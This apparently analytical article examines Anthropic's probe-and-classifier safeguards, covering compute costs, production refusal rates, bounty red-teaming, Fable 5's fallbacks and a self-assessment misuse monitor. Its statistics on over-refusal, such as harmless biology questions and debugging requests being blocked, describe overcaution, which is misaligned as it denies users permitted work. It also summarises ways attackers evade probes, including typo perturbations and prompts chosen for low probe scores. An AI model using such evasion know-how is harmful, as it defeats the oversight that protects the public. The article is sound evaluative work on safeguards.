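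The production campaign tested the probe directly. An exchange that stays below the probe's escalation threshold gets past the whole system, yet red-teamers found only one high-risk vulnerability. This is evidence that bounty participants could not easily use ordinary prompting to stay below the threshold and still get detailed answers.

The red-teaming doesn't show that probes are harder to fool than external classifiers, because nobody ran a matching campaign against the probe alone or against Sonnet 4.5 with only the external classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the one successful attack avoided escalation or got through after the classifier had examined it.

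Evidence from other probes is mixed. *Trojan-Speak* found that text classifiers alone were not enough against attackers who can fine-tune the guarded model, but that activation probes substantially improved robustness. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that typing errors, averaging 3.3 character edits per prompt, cut a linear probe's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%. That probe read only one position in the text, whereas Anthropic's combines scores from many tokens, which should make it less sensitive to small changes.

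*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe against attacks designed to evade it. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack from two of the strategies, but only 65% of the attacks the researchers had selected for their low probe scores. Bounty participants wouldn't normally see such scores, and the 2026 paper doesn't test attackers who could use the production probe's scores to refine their prompts.

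## Compute and refusals in production

A classifier's compute use and its refusals of ordinary users depend on what people send to Claude, so Cunningham and colleagues compared the refusal rates of their four designs on production traffic, along with the compute each design adds.

| System | Relative compute | Production refusal rate | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
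| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production design | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

The compute figures are relative to the separate classifiers, Anthropic's rebuilt version of its first system. The production design's figure of 3.5 means it uses 3.5% of the compute those classifiers added to running Claude, not 3.5% of the compute Claude itself uses.

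The production design uses by far the least compute, but it refused about 39% more queries than the two-stage cascade. The probe may be partly responsible, since it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did in the tests on stored attacks. The traffic may also have differed, because the systems guarded different models at different times. More chemistry students or attackers in a given week would raise the refusal rate even if the classifier stayed the same.

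### The shadow deployment

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the production design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real conversations without affecting the answers users got. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared nearly all of it, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Anthropic's announcement calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that were refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the rate of false alarms could be lower. The paper is also inconsistent about the measurement period. The main text attributes the 0.05% to the month-long shadow deployment, while the appendix attributes all four refusal rates to each system's first week in production.

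A shadow deployment measures compute and flags on realistic traffic, but not what people do after a refusal. Some users would reword a harmless question and get an answer, while others would give up. Attackers would also try again, but the month of traffic contains no attempts to get past this system's refusals.

### How much of the saving came from the design

The two-stage cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but it also used newer models and a more efficient inference pipeline. Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second-stage classifier alone cut compute threefold, from 150 to about 50 on the table's scale. Adding the lighter first stage lowers it to 27.8, a further reduction of only 1.8 times.

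These figures don't fit together exactly. By the formula for a cascade's compute, this cascade should use 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. If the cascade uses 27.8, the updated classifier should use about 64 rather than 50, which is a 2.3-fold reduction rather than a 3-fold one. Rounding in the published figures could explain most of the gap.

In the production design, the probe uses almost no compute, so nearly all the compute goes to running the external classifier on 5.5% of traffic. If running that classifier on all traffic takes 64 units of compute, running it on 5.5% takes 3.5, which matches the figure in the table. If the full run takes 50 units, 5.5% takes 2.75.

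The total saving, from 150 to 3.5, is about 43-fold. Newer models and pipeline work account for a factor of 2.3 to 3, and screening with a probe accounts for the remaining factor of 14 to 18. The newer models and pipeline work still removed more compute in absolute terms, 86 to 100 of the 146.5 points saved, because they came first, when there was more to remove.

The escalation rate limits how much compute the probe can save. If 5.5% of traffic needs the external classifier, two-stage screening can't reduce compute by more than a factor of about 18, even if the probe itself uses none. The 100-fold reduction on stored attacks required an escalation rate of about 1%. Anthropic could get closer to that rate in production by raising the probe's threshold, but then more attacks would never reach the second stage.

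### The 40-fold, 1% and 87% claims

Anthropic's best-known figures for the new system use different baselines, and each comparison needs some care.

The 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four systems and 50% more than the separate classifiers it replaced. The production design uses about 29 times less compute than those separate classifiers, and this figure is more useful for judging progress since the first generation.

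Anthropic also says the system adds roughly 1% to compute when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. The first generation added 23.7%, and 3.5% of that is 0.83%, but the close agreement with 1% may be partly luck because the two overheads are for different models. The 23.7% is for classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a classifier of a given size adds a smaller percentage to the compute of a model that uses more of it. At list prices, Opus 4 cost five times as much per token as Sonnet 4.5, the model the production design guards. If prices are a fair guide to compute, a 1% overhead on Opus 4 would be about 5% on Sonnet 4.5. Neither the paper nor the announcement gives the overhead for Sonnet 4.5.

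The 87% drop in refusals is the least informative of the three claims. It compares two different measures. The 0.38% reported in 2025 was the increase in refusals over conversations without classifiers, and it wasn't statistically significant. The newer figure, 0.05%, is the share of all queries that the system flagged.

The production design's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the rebuilt first-generation system's 0.073%. Most of the apparent improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% was therefore already present in the rebuilt system, which used separate classifiers and no probe. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade also refused fewer queries than the production design, so moving to a probe saved a lot of compute but did not reduce refusals further.

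### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-access version of its most capable model at the time. The same underlying model is available to a few trusted partners as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models confirms that the safeguard against cyberattacks has the same basic design as the production system, a probe followed by a language-model classifier.

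The training data differ from those in the original recipe. Anthropic started with a collection of harmful cyber exchanges, imitated the kinds of jailbreak it worried about most, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible. The description gives no escalation rate or compute cost, and the figures for Sonnet 4.5 may not apply.

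Fable 5 also has new classifiers for biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). It keeps the narrower classifiers for chemical and biological weapons from earlier models. Anthropic's list of these safeguards does not disclose the design of the new or the older classifiers, so they may or may not use probes.

Flagged requests usually lead to a fallback instead of a refusal. In Claude's apps, an Opus model answers the request and the user sees a notice about the switch. According to Anthropic's system card, the developer API blocks flagged requests by default, but developers can turn on automatic fallback. A false alarm can therefore mean a slightly weaker answer in the apps and no answer through the API.

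A fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive to the user, much as escalation does in a cascade, so the developer can flag more requests, and Anthropic flagged many more. It said in its launch announcement that fallbacks happen in under 5% of sessions on average and that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious. Most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic preferred to release the new model early with overly broad safeguards rather than delay it.

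### A small outside test

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test on a personal website, gives some idea of how broad those safeguards were. It used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of them. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
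|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how many phases can coexist in a chemical mixture. The software returned an error message that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, so these were refusals rather than fallbacks.

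The overall block rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects. The safeguards blocked 72% of the questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, and none in the other subjects. The tester used only the first 15 questions in each subject, so the rates are very uncertain. For example, zero blocks in computer security is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. According to the page, the result is also a snapshot, since Anthropic can change the classifier without changing the model.

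Many of the blocks in biology and chemistry described in the test as a misfire were probably intended, because Anthropic decided to send most such requests to Opus. If the classifier was correctly applying a rule that covered nearly all of biology, a more accurate one would not have prevented them.

### Changing the rules and the thresholds

Anthropic sets the classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this allowance for uncertainty a safety margin. In its later account of the cyber safeguards, Anthropic divides requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual-use requests can serve both attackers and defenders. Fable 5 is supposed to block the first two categories, but it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.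 Anthropic made the safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin soon affected programmers more. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access resumed on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

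The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish by how much. Debugging is on the company's list of benign uses, so these flags are false alarms. The benefit may also have been small, because several weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and the company considered the bypass to involve only routine defensive work. The 99% figure applies only to that bypass technique and doesn't measure how the classifier handles others.

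In August, by contrast, Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology safeguards so that they triggered less often. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data and retrained the classifier (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

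This is the clearest evidence that refusals depend heavily on the rules. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a new constitution and new data, and doesn't mention a new architecture. Some of the gain may have come from better classification, since the company also says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Anthropic checked that the classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but didn't say how many such requests it missed.

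Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model keeps additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a claimed 60% reduction in false positives from changes to the cyber safeguards. If the baseline is Fable 5 after July, part of that reduction may just reverse the increase caused by the July classifier.

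### Queries, sessions and fallbacks

It is tempting to line up 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 with nearly 5% for Fable 5 and conclude that false alarms became a hundred times more common. But the first figure counts queries and the second counts sessions, which can contain many queries. If each query has a probability q of being flagged, and flags are independent, the probability of at least one flag in a session of n queries is:

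P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.05%, a session of 10 queries has about a 0.5% chance of a flag, and a session of 100 has a 4.9% chance. The same rate per query could therefore produce both published figures if sessions were long enough. If sessions averaged only 10 queries, a session rate of 5% would imply about 0.5% per query, ten times the Sonnet figure.

Flags aren't independent, because a biologist is likely to trigger the classifier repeatedly while a novelist may never trigger it. Flags are therefore concentrated in fewer sessions, and the rate per query can be higher than the same session rate would imply if flags were independent. The model can also be nearly useless for some professions even when the average flag rate is low. Fable 5's safeguards cover more topics than the weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, so even rates per query would not allow a fair comparison of the architectures.

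Percentage reductions are harder still to compare. The 85% cut in August applies only to biology fallbacks, and Anthropic did not publish their share of all fallbacks. If biology had caused half of them, the total would have fallen by about 43%, and if it had caused a fifth, by 17%. The 60% cut for Fable 5.1 applies to false positives in cybersecurity, which differ from fallbacks because some fallbacks are correct.

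The false-positive rate of a newer monitoring method is also easy to misread. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes asking Claude to assess each conversation right after it responds. The model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so an assessment takes only a short instruction and a few extra tokens. Like a probe, this method reuses the guarded model's computation, but it produces a written judgement instead of a score.

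On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier supplied the reference labels, the test can't reveal harmful conversations that both methods missed. The system only marks conversations for further investigation and does not block them, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Anthropic can therefore tolerate more false alarms than it could with refusals, because the user still gets an answer. A 1% rate would be very high for refusals, since it would block 10,000 of every million harmless conversations.

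All these rates can also go out of date quickly. In an October entry in its safety roadmap, Anthropic compared a new automated red-teaming system with bounty campaigns against its biological weapons classifiers. Those campaigns ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026 and covered three generations of production classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human attack on all 24 combinations of question and classifier, and was usually far faster. Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for each generation.

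In November, Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reported that Anthropic was urging developers to measure both how often models comply with harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones. Its own announcements of updates to Fable 5 fell short of this advice. On 30 June it gave a figure for blocked attacks but none for the extra false alarms, and in August it gave a figure for avoided fallbacks but none for harmful requests that the new classifier let through.
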